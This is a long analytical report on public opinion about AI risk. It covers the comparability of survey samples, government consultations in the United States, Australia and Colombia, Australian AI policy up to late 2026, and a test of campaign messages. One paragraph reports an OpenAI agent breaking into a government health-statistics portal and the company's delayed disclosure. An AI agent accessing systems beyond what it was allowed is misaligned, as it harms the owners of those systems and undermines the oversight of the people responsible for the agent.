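A US study provides direct evidence of the problem. In late 2024, researchers gave the same questionnaire on attitudes to AI to 1,510 people from Prolific and 1,099 people from panels that matched the census more closely, including on education and income. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports that the two samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the other sample. The Prolific sample also saw AI as less of a threat. Differences in age, sex, income, politics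 and experience of AI did not explain this gap, so adjusting for them would not fix the results.

This suggests that surveys through Prolific may understate Americans' fear of AI, including surveys that asked people to name causes of extinction. Familiarity with AI could still make people on Prolific more likely to think of it unprompted, so those answers might be biased in either direction. The direction of the error is even less certain for the Global Dialogues, because the comparison covered only one rich country. In places where fewer people have internet access, those who answer surveys online may differ even more from the rest of the population.

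## Written consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia

In a written consultation, a government publishes its questions and hears from whoever chooses to reply, whereas a survey company recruits and pays the participants in the Global Dialogues.

### From questions to a response

Submissions range from a single paragraph to a long report. Officials sort them by theme, publish those that are not confidential, and write a response. A good response explains which suggestions the government accepts and why it rejects others. Ministers make the decision and don't have to follow the majority of submissions.

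The people who reply tend to have time, expertise or a stake in the result. One American consultation on AI had 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions. At ten minutes for each sub-question, a full reply would take almost nine hours. Expertise also helps. *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response* (Campbell, 2024) reports that Australian officials cited the submission of a research centre on automated decision-making. *Government releases interim report on safe and responsible AI* (Copyright Agency, 2024) lists authors', publishers' and visual artists' associations among the respondents to the same consultation. These groups have a stake because AI companies train their models on books and pictures.

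People who are very worried about losing control of AI might write a submission, as might companies that expect new rules to cost them money, but people who are only mildly worried have little reason to. The share of submissions that mention a catastrophe could therefore be well above or below the share of the public that fears one.

### How the three governments asked

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, partly because all three governments published the comments they received. The table gives their account, with percentages for Australia based on the published submissions.

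| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Request for comment on powerful AI models with openly available weights | Discussion paper on safe and responsible AI | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable adoption of AI |
| Window | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 326 | 510, of which 447 are public | 73 |
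| Main respondents | Individuals 74%, firms 9%, research bodies 8% | Individuals 36%, firms 24%, research bodies 15% | Academia 58%, private sector 25%, public bodies 11% |
| Outreach | Official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks | Website, online town hall and 11 roundtables | Website and social media |
| Result | Report in July 2024 that did not show what the comments had changed | Interim response in January 2024, with a temporary expert group and plans to consult on mandatory safeguards | Final roadmap on 12 February 2024, with no changes pointed out |

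The American consultation, on publishing the weights of AI models, was the closest of the three to long-range risk. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a company that publishes them can't take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, ran the consultation under an order from President Biden. Many respondents answered only a few of the questions, and some seemed confused by them. Anonymous contributors strongly favoured open models.

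Colombia's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement. One respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. The ministry posted about the consultation on social media on 1 February, five days before the deadline. Only one of the 73 respondents counted as an individual rather than as part of a sector such as universities or companies.

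The Australian department made more effort, holding an online town hall with 345 participants and roundtables with another 204, although it did not publish the participants' names. During the consultation, a royal commission published its final report on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used an automated system to reclaim welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have encouraged people to respond.

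The number of ordinary Australians who wrote in is uncertain. Aaronson and Moreno count 161 individuals among the 447 published submissions, or 36%, while the government's own figure is about 20%. Confidential submissions can't explain the whole difference, because even if all 63 came from organisations, individuals would still have sent 161 of 510, or 32%. Aaronson and Moreno probably classified some people differently from the government, such as academics or consultants who wrote under their own names.

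### Whether the governments failed to listen

Aaronson and Moreno asked five questions about each country: how and when the government consulted, what information it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who took part, and whether it showed that it had used the replies. They then placed the countries on a scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) with five levels, which are informing the public, consulting it, involving it, collaborating with it and giving it the final decision. They added two levels after "consult", acknowledging comments and responding to them. They judged that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged, but that none was responsive, because none "really took the comments they received and changed policies".

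The study's best evidence is on outreach. Nine days is too short for most people to hear about a consultation, find a draft that was not attached to it, and comment. Aaronson and Moreno also criticise the governments because less than 1% of each population replied, but this is a poor test. One per cent of Australians would be more than 250,000 people, and a department could hardly read that many submissions properly. It is also unclear whether the American respondents were "insiders", as the paper claims, since 241 of the 326 were individuals and a third of those were anonymous.

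The charge that a government did not listen is harder to prove. A government can read a submission carefully and reject it, or agree with it and keep a policy it had already planned. To show that comments had no influence, one would need to compare the policy before and after the consultation, and preferably know what officials would have done without it.

Aaronson and Moreno found that Colombia's final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not highlight any changes. The ministry told them by email that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. Staff could have read the 73 replies in six days, but could not have rethought a national plan in that time. The ministry had also consulted academics and industry beforehand, so it may have considered the main choices settled. Comparing the two versions line by line would show whether the ministry's account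 is accurate.

For the United States, Aaronson and Moreno rely mainly on the fact that NTIA did not explain how it used the comments. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech on 21 March 2024 that the agency had "listened to concerns", without saying what they were. By the paper's timeline, the consultation still had six days to run, so the speech could not have summarised all the comments. The July report mentioned that NTIA had asked for comments but did not show their effect. This is a failure of accountability, since respondents could not tell whether anyone had used their work, but it doesn't establish that the comments had no effect.

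Aaronson and Moreno's verdict is weakest for Australia. They describe how the government matched public concerns to planned measures, replied to suggestions from a software company, an insurance association and an anonymous individual, and created an expert group after respondents asked for specialist oversight in their submissions. Yet they give Australia the same rating as Colombia. The law firm Mallesons concluded at the time, in its summary *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, that the government would seek to regulate AI and would not rely on voluntary commitments alone. At the beginning of 2024, it was too early to say that Australia had ignored its respondents.

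### What the Australian submissions contained

The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) reports that almost all submissions wanted the government to act against the harms of AI. Respondents broadly agreed that voluntary promises from companies were insufficient for systems that could cause harm. But industry groups generally preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI act.

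Submissions covered bias, inaccurate results, deepfake pornography, misinformation and long-term risks. Many respondents mentioned dangerous frontier models and harm that could spread at unprecedented speed, and the government's summary refers to "catastrophic and unforeseen harms". Long-term risks came up more than in the British dialogues on public services, probably because respondents could choose their topics and people worried about catastrophe had a reason to volunteer. The summary does not give the number of submissions that raised each risk, so it is unclear whether concern about catastrophe was widespread or limited to a few motivated respondents.

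Security was outside the scope of the discussion paper, and the paper's questions offered no obvious place to mention cyberattacks. Many submissions still raised security concerns, including the danger that AI would help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

### A representative survey alongside the consultation

Between 18 January and 5 February 2024, researchers at the University of Queensland and Ready Research asked 1,141 adults about similar subjects in the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA). The survey began the day after the government published its interim response. Respondents came from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and state, so they had not come forward out of a special interest in AI policy.

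The researchers adjusted the results using multilevel regression with poststratification. They used a statistical model to estimate the answers of each group of people, such as women in their thirties with a degree who live in Victoria, then weighted each group by its size in the 2021 census. If θⱼ is the estimated share of group j that agrees with a statement and Nⱼ is the group's size, the national estimate is ΣNⱼθⱼ/ΣNⱼ. Suppose graduates make up half of a sample but 30% of the population, and 60% of graduates and 80% of other people want a regulator. The raw result is 70%, but the adjusted one is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 80 = 74%. Like simpler kinds of weighting, the method can't correct for other ways in which panel members differ from the population.

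SARA asked about 14 possible bad outcomes. People worried most about systems that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024, *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*). Other leading worries were cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, unemployment and failures in critical infrastructure. People worried least about AI-assisted surveillance and biased decisions.

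Respondents also chose three priorities for the government from a list, and "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" came first. At least a quarter chose a separate item, preventing human extinction. The top item is as vague as the Swiss survey's option on "dangerous" AI, and few people would leave it out. The extinction item is narrower, so its result is clearer evidence of concern about long-range risk.

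The people who ran the survey also work on AI risk. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a large database of such risks that Saeri, Graham and Noetel helped compile. A fund connected with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI, paid for SARA. The researchers' interests may have shaped the lists from which people chose, though neither their work nor the funding makes the answers false.

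### Where the survey and the government differed

Noetel and colleagues argue that Australians want a more safety-focused approach than the interim response offered. The response did give the most detail on laws already under way.

| Concern | Position in SARA | Interim response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse or accidents that harm people | Among the top worries | Further consultation on mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses, and international work on frontier models |
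| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Among the top worries | Outside the discussion paper's scope, with a reference to the existing cybersecurity strategy |
| Job loss | Among the top worries | Brief mention of labour markets, with more on jobs that AI could create |
| Privacy, online safety and misinformation | Some concern, but not the leading worries | Privacy reforms, a review of the online safety law and a planned law on misinformation |

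The government had reasons for its choice. It already had bills, reviews and regulators for privacy and online abuse, so it could act on those problems quickly. Frontier models came from overseas companies, and Australia alone could do little about their design. Officials had also seen from Robodebt how much harm a simple automated system can do. The government could not have used SARA's results because it published its response before the survey began.

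Other surveys partly support the government's list. Roy Morgan (2025), an Australian polling company, asked people to explain in their own words why they thought AI solved or created problems. Their worries included misinformation, threats to jobs and a loss of human creativity. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that 78% of Australians were concerned about negative outcomes, such as inaccurate results and misinformation.

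SARA's result on misuse also has independent support. Canberra Daily reports that in Australian National University surveys of more than 12,000 people in November 2024 and July 2025, respondents considered the weaponisation of AI the most serious of 15 threats to the country. In the Minderoo Foundation's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a report for an AI safety campaign, the top concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. The government seems to have been right that people cared about privacy and misinformation, but its response offered little on jobs and cyberattacks, which several surveys suggest mattered at least as much. The ranking of catastrophe depends more on SARA's wording.

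The interim response acknowledged "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI" and promised to consider specific obligations for frontier models. Noetel and colleagues describe the plan as "targeted and voluntary", which fits its immediate steps of a voluntary safety standard and voluntary labels on AI-generated material. It was not yet clear whether the government would follow these with binding rules.

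### What Australia did next

The Australian government proposed mandatory safeguards, but in 2025 it dropped plans for a dedicated AI act and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*. The temporary expert group had stopped work in September 2024. Submissions had asked for a permanent body, but by March 2026 the government had also scrapped its own plan for an expert advisory body (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026, *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*). It did announce an AI Safety Institute. In a reply to a Senate inquiry, the government strongly emphasised data centres, local industry and investment (Australian Government, 2026).

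Australian policy changed again on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards and an Office of AI in his own department. Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* notes that the main AI policy instruments then in force were still voluntary. The speech was mostly about copyright, jobs, national control of technology, and data centres' energy and water use.

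Rules for frontier AI gained prominence after an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for health statistics in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Albanese called the direct consequences minor, so the breach itself counts as a near-term harm.

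On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six: keeping systems secure throughout development and use, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation, reporting incidents rapidly, publishing safety frameworks, and adapting when standards change. A new regulator would enforce these duties with penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government also accepted advice to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

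Many submissions had asked for testing and binding rules in 2023, and 86% of SARA's respondents had wanted a dedicated regulator in 2024. It seems unlikely that either led to the result, because the government had their views for more than two years and moved away from binding rules in the meantime. The timing suggests that the breach did more to bring about the safety duties, although it can't explain the July speech, which came before OpenAI told the government about the breach. Public unease may have contributed to both the duties and the speech. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found in 2026 that 64% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, 12 points more than in 2024.

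The November plan is not yet law. The government has not published a draft bill, a starting date or the threshold at which a model counts as frontier AI. In July it expected to introduce its legislation on national standards in early 2027.

### No demand, or no response

When a government does little about AI risk, the public may not have asked for action, or it may have asked and been ignored. In the first case, campaigners would need to persuade more people, and in the second, they would need to pressure ministers who already know what people want.

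Low turnout alone doesn't show whether people were indifferent to a consultation or unaware of it. Australia's 2023 consultation received 510 submissions, but nobody knows how many people heard about it. If 20,000 Australians did, about 2.5% of them responded, which is respectable for a task that takes hours. If ten million did, 510 submissions would suggest indifference.

Surveys are better evidence of demand, particularly when respondents have to weigh a trade-off. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a second SARA survey of 933 people, in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. That answer involved no trade-off, but 80% also said they would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. However, the question assumes that the delay would work, which some members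 of Project Save the World's inquiry doubted.

The strength of the demand also depends on the choices offered. In the second SARA survey, 72% chose managing risks when the only alternative was driving innovation. The Minderoo Foundation (2025) offered focus groups a third option, a "balanced approach" with clear rules that still allow innovation, and participants clearly preferred it to both strict and minimal rules. Most Australians evidently want rules, but these results don't show how strict the rules should be.

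In January 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, said the government had "heard loud and clear" that Australians wanted stronger safeguards for higher-risk AI, according to iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*. The government's decision in 2025 to drop the planned act is therefore better evidence of a failure to respond to the public than anything in the three-country study. Ministers could defend the decision as a disagreement with the public, using the argument of the Productivity Commission, an official advisory body, that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort" because badly designed rules would slow innovation.

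Weak pressure from voters may have made the decision easier, since a minister could disappoint most of the public on AI and expect few people to change their vote over it. Australians supported regulation when asked, but other issues concerned them more. HRD Australia's *AI ranks among top ethical challenges for Australians in 2025* (2025) describes a 2025 survey for the Governance Institute of Australia in which AI came behind the cost of living and housing, even in a list of ethical challenges.

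Aaronson and Moreno did not compare the American or Colombian consultation with a survey on the same proposals. The 73 Colombian replies show that the ministry did little to find out what people wanted, but not whether Colombians wanted the roadmap to address loss of control over AI or anything else it left out.

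## From concern to action: a five-country survey and a test of messages

Australians wanted rules for AI but ranked other issues above it. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses media and polling to raise concern about AI, found a similar pattern in June 2025 when it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It announced the results in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) combines that survey with a later test of which messages might persuade people to act. It concludes that even campaigners whose main fear is catastrophe should talk to the public about jobs and children, because talk of extinction has not mobilised people.

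### Widespread worry and low priority

Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. They cite "various polls", including Seismic's survey and a 2023 British government survey, so this is a rounded figure for several populations, not an exact result for June 2025. In Seismic's survey, 60% were concerned that AI would replace human relationships, and 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs. Concern about losing control therefore seems about as widespread as the leading near-term worries when people rate each worry separately.

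AI did much worse against other public problems, with respondents considering its use less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others. The comparison is a little unfair, because "the use of AI" is a technology and the other items are mostly harms. A woman who fears that software will take her job can reasonably put unemployment first, and a father who worries about his son's attachment to a chatbot might choose mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues interpret the result similarly. They think most people see AI as one of a set of changes making life more pressured and less stable.

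If they are right, the low ranking understates how much people care about near-term harm from AI. It probably understates concern about loss of control much less, because none of the higher-ranked problems obviously covers that fear.

### AI among other issues in 2026

In July 2025 the Seismic Foundation claimed that AI was about to become a mainstream public concern. A 2026 poll by the British research firm Public First, covering more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, gives this claim some support. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third of respondents placed the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Common worries included job loss, misuse and loss of human control, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

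This result is compatible with the low ranking in Seismic's survey, because the questions differ. Public First counted everyone who put AI among their top concerns, including people who worried more about inflation or war. If respondents had chosen three concerns from a list of 12, for example, each concern would have been chosen by 25% of them on average, and AI could have reached 35% even if hardly anyone ranked it first. Asking about the next five years also favours a technology that people expect to grow over a problem they already have. The countries differ too, but Public First's inclusion of places such as Nigeria, India and Brazil probably didn't raise the figure, because people in emerging economies were generally more hopeful about AI.

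Opinion in the United States has become gloomier. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reports for Politico that 39% of Americans told Public First in 2024 that AI would make society better and 34% that it would make society worse. In 2026 the figures were 31% and 40%. The top American worries in the 2026 poll were misinformation, deepfakes and job loss. The change is not worldwide. *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (Ipsos, 2026), part of a 32-country survey, found that attitudes to AI had not shifted much since the jump that followed ChatGPT's release.

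The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a harder test, because voters had to weigh AI against every other issue. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that the economy came first in a Pew Research Center survey. According to NDTV's *Trump, Iran, Economy*, government ethics came second in Pew's open question, named by only 9%. No more than 9% can therefore have named AI, even though half of Americans had told Pew they were very concerned about its role in the economy.

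Other polls before the election gave similar results. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a survey in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI. A September Emerson poll did put AI regulation among the most important factors in people's votes, alongside the war, jobs and petrol prices. But Emerson chose the issues respondents rated, so the poll measured how voters reacted to AI once the pollster had raised it.

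Part of the drop from recognition to salience occurs because people can call any number of issues very important, but can give only one answer to an open question about the most important issue. Hartig reports that clear majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters considered the future of democracy very important to their vote. If the second most common answer to the open question drew only 9%, democracy must also have fallen from a majority to 9% or less. A steep drop is evidently normal for serious issues, so showing that people ignore AI for special psychological reasons would require evidence that its drop is unusually steep.

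### Support for rules, and what people would give up for them

Most people who rank AI low still want more rules for it. In Seismic's survey, people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by three to one. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) found in an earlier Public First poll that majorities of British adults supported measures including labels on AI-generated content, legal liability for AI companies, limits on the export of advanced AI, and disclosure of how companies train their models.

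A ban on new AI research was the only policy in the British poll that more people called a bad idea than a good one. But only 21% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of American voters in a September 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. People can, without contradiction, oppose this one goal of AI research and want other AI research to continue, for example in medicine.

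Labels and liability had majority support, but none of these questions mentioned a trade-off. When Dupont and colleagues asked British adults to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if countries such as China took the lead, 43% chose responsible development and 39% chose the frontier.

That question may mean something different now. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries Public First polled believe China is already ahead of the United States in AI, and Dahlkamp's account puts Britain among them. To someone who thinks China is already ahead, "letting China take the lead" isn't much of a sacrifice. A new poll with the 2024 wording could find more support for responsible development even if people's values had not changed.

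Other pollsters have described the trade-off differently. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of Americans wanted companies to get AI right even if that slowed progress (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025). The only alternative was to rush and risk mistakes, which few people would choose in any field. In a survey for Google in 21 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that 58% of people preferred advancing science through AI innovation, while 41% preferred protecting affected industries through regulation. That wording presented regulation as help for old businesses and didn't mention protecting people.

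The next table adds two questions about the pace of AI development that mention no downside. The 2023 figures come from another AI Policy Institute poll, reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The 2026 figures come from a joint poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, covered in an AP report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

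| Choice | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI down or speed it up | AI Policy Institute, US voters, August 2023 | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Responsible development even if China leads, or staying at the frontier | Public First, British adults, 2024 | 43% responsible, 39% frontier |
| Getting AI right even if progress is slower, or moving fast with mistakes | Axios Harris, Americans, 2025 | 77% get it right, 23% move fast |
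| Scientific advances through AI, or protecting industries through regulation | Ipsos for Google, 21 countries, September–October 2025 | 58% advances, 41% protection |
| Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | AP-NORC, US adults, autumn 2026 | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

Respondents were not told in any of these questions how much safer the slower or stricter option would be. The Australian survey that offered a ten-year delay in return for a tenfold cut in the risk of catastrophe was more informative, because respondents knew both the length of the delay and the benefit.

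In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half gave that rating to competition with China. This suggests that many would put control ahead of competition, but the poll asked people to rate each priority separately, not to choose between them.

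In a September 2026 CBS News poll, Americans wanted AI development to slow down, though very few wanted it to stop altogether. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The country could do both only if China slowed down too. Some respondents may have had an agreement between the two countries in mind, but many probably judged each statement separately, as in the Yahoo poll on extinction. Similarly, in the online discussions on AI governance, agreement on broad aims weakened as the decisions became narrower. A government that relied on the first answer to justify slowing AI development could lose much of its support once opponents mentioned China.

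### Eighteen messages on six themes

Personal action is harder to measure than policy support, so pollsters usually just ask people what they intend to do. In late 2025, the campaign group Demand Progress commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters about a bill to stop US states from regulating AI. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed the bill. Voters in a real election would know more about the candidate than the one fact this question gave, and the midterm polls suggest that prices or the war would matter more to most of them.

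*From Catastrophic to Concrete* aimed to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans from online panels compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, each respondent saw four random messages and chose the most and the least compelling. This method, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, prevents respondents from rating every message highly.

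The 15 rounds produced a lot of data from a fairly small sample. Respondents completed 1,063 × 15 = 15,945 rounds and saw 15,945 × 4 = 63,780 messages, which is about 3,540 showings for each of the 18 messages. If people had chosen at random, each message would have been picked as most compelling about 886 times and as least compelling about 886 times.

A simple score for a message is (B − W)/N, where B is the number of times people chose it as best, W the number of times they chose it as worst, and N the number of times it was shown. If a message was shown 3,540 times, and people chose it as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times, its score would be (1,200 − 700)/3,540, or about 0.14. A score of zero means people chose the message as best and as worst equally often, which is also how Trippenbach and colleagues explain a zero in their results.

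Chance should affect these scores very little. A realistic margin of error is about 0.04. The margin would be about 0.02 if all 3,540 showings were independent, but each person saw the same message three or four times and presumably judged it similarly each time.

| Theme | Position | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | Messages that described a risk worked better than appeals to consensus |
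| Children | Second | Its three messages scored most alike, and women responded more strongly than men |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Third | Modest scores, with most of the appeal among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality and mental health | Between third and last | More often among the least compelling, though people aged 25 to 34 responded well to inequality |
| Existential risk | Last | Worst or second worst in most groups, fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

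The paper's abstract says existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", which overstates the detailed results. Still, the theme came last overall, and no age or political group seems to have found it especially persuasive.

### What the ranking can and cannot show

The scores are relative. Every round produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to about zero. Some themes must therefore score above zero and others below, whether all the messages are persuasive or none are. The test had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show whether the winning messages would make anyone more likely to act. Nor did anyone observe what respondents did afterwards.

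An average score can also hide a minority who strongly favour a message. Suppose people choose message A as best in 30% of its showings and as worst in 45%, while for message B the shares are 20% and 5%. A scores −0.15 and B scores +0.15, even though people chose A as best more often. B is the better choice for a campaign that needs majority support, but A might work better for one that needs a few thousand people to write letters, if the people who liked it felt strongly. Messages about extinction could follow this pattern, and the shares of best and worst choices for each message would show whether they do.

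Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, scored higher than inequality and mental health, which are much closer to daily life. This doesn't fit the claim that people ignore distant dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that global tensions raised the score. Another possibility is that people find a human attacker easier to believe in than an AI system with aims of its own. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, more Americans were concerned about people who use AI to do harm than about autonomous agents, which is consistent with this explanation.

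Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could also change its average a lot. An unpopular message about an AI therapist making a user doubt reality lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been zero. Better or worse writing might have changed the order of the middle themes, but it seems less likely to have moved existential risk from last place to first.

The most serious difficulty is that focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. If that is typical, the jobs theme, which people found most compelling, may lead them to retrain more often than to write to Congress. The children theme might be better for a campaign, because parents can't solve the problem by learning a new skill.

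All four named authors worked for organisations with an interest in campaigns or AI policy. Two were at the Seismic Foundation, one at Blue State, a communications agency, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The Seismic Foundation had argued for a focus on personal concerns in July 2025, three months before the test, so the result supported a strategy it had already announced. But the authors take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last.

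Seismic also looked for the people most likely to act. Respondents in the five-country survey placed themselves between pairs of opposing statements on 15 subjects. Analysts combined answers that tended to go together, then used a statistical model to sort respondents into 20 groups with similar views. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these groups in particular. "World Guardians" are relatively affluent people who vote regularly and sign petitions, and 60% of them think there is too little AI regulation. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI enthusiastically but worry about their own jobs, and they join protests more often than average. Both groups look ready to act partly because Seismic selected them for being active already. Seismic has not yet shown that they would add AI to the causes they support.

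### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death causes anxiety, and people protect themselves by dismissing the reminder or clinging more tightly to what they already believe. A message that everyone will die might therefore catch people's attention and then put them off.

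The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If some ability of AI systems doubles every six months, it will double ten times in five years and become 1,024 times as great. Someone who expects every six months to add only as much as the first six months did would predict an 11-fold increase. To that person, a forecast of very powerful AI within a few years could sound absurd even if it followed from the current trend.

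The third is the lack of a personal reference point. People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most adults have lost a job or know someone who has, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the nearest reference for many people is a film such as *The Terminator*.

The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to AI. The indirect evidence against the first is fairly strong. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, and the audience at Harvard gave higher estimates after an hour on the subject, though neither study measured whether people later avoided thinking about it. The children theme was also among the most persuasive, even though it involves death: focus groups kept mentioning two teenagers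 who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is another problem for the first explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as a success in making the public care about a danger, and suggest that it worked because many viewers remembered the Second World War or had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That supports the idea that personal reference points matter, but it doesn't explain why a film about mass death didn't drive its audience away.

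The evidence on whether people underestimate exponential growth is mixed. In Public First's 2024 poll, 54% of British adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected, as one would expect if people underestimate such growth. But 47% thought AI could reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, so rapid progress is evidently what many people expect. By 2026, most Americans thought AI was progressing too fast.

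Of the three, a personal reference point has the best support. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of Americans strongly oppose it. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who fear technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%. Many people also have first-hand experience of near-term harm. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 43% of people in an international survey had personally experienced or witnessed negative outcomes from AI.

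Trippenbach and colleagues also use Google searches, the closest thing in the paper to observed behaviour. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even around the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after reports of a teenager's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. But people search for a story to find out what happened, and there was a specific death to read about. Someone afraid of catastrophe might also type "will AI kill us" instead of "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search data is volatile and doesn't reliably predict lasting public pressure.

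### Other reasons for not acting

Simpler explanations may account for much of the gap. One is that people think a catastrophe is possible but unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several studies in which both experts and the public considered catastrophic risks from AI improbable. Someone who puts the chance at 1% over her lifetime can say it worries her and still spend her time caring for her mother. But this can't explain everyone. In the poll The Argument published in June 2026, 27% of American voters said humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, yet very few made AI a top issue. Unless most of those answers were casual, something besides low perceived likelihood kept these voters from making AI a priority.

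Distrust might also keep concerned people from acting. In Seismic's survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes people in North America and Europe as more sceptical than those in Southeast Asia, who had the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI. People who distrust AI companies have a reason to want regulation, but if they also distrust their government, they might think asking for it is pointless and never sign a petition, even if they agree with every warning.

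American voters who care about AI also have trouble voting on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, but few people thought either main party had an advantage on the issue. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI will sensibly choose between them on other issues, such as health care. AI may therefore have little influence on votes partly because of what the parties offer, and that could change quickly if one of them took up the subject.

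People may also feel that nothing they do will make a difference. Seismic's respondents tended to see technological change as something that happens to them. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job and also mentions *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he says. He can picture both the near-term harm to himself and the catastrophe, but he sees no way to influence either. One interview cannot show how common this feeling is.

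Opposition to data centres fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea of personal relevance. A data centre is nearby, but it also needs planning permission. Residents can go to the meeting where officials decide whether to grant it, whereas someone worried about a model in a company's laboratory has no such meeting.

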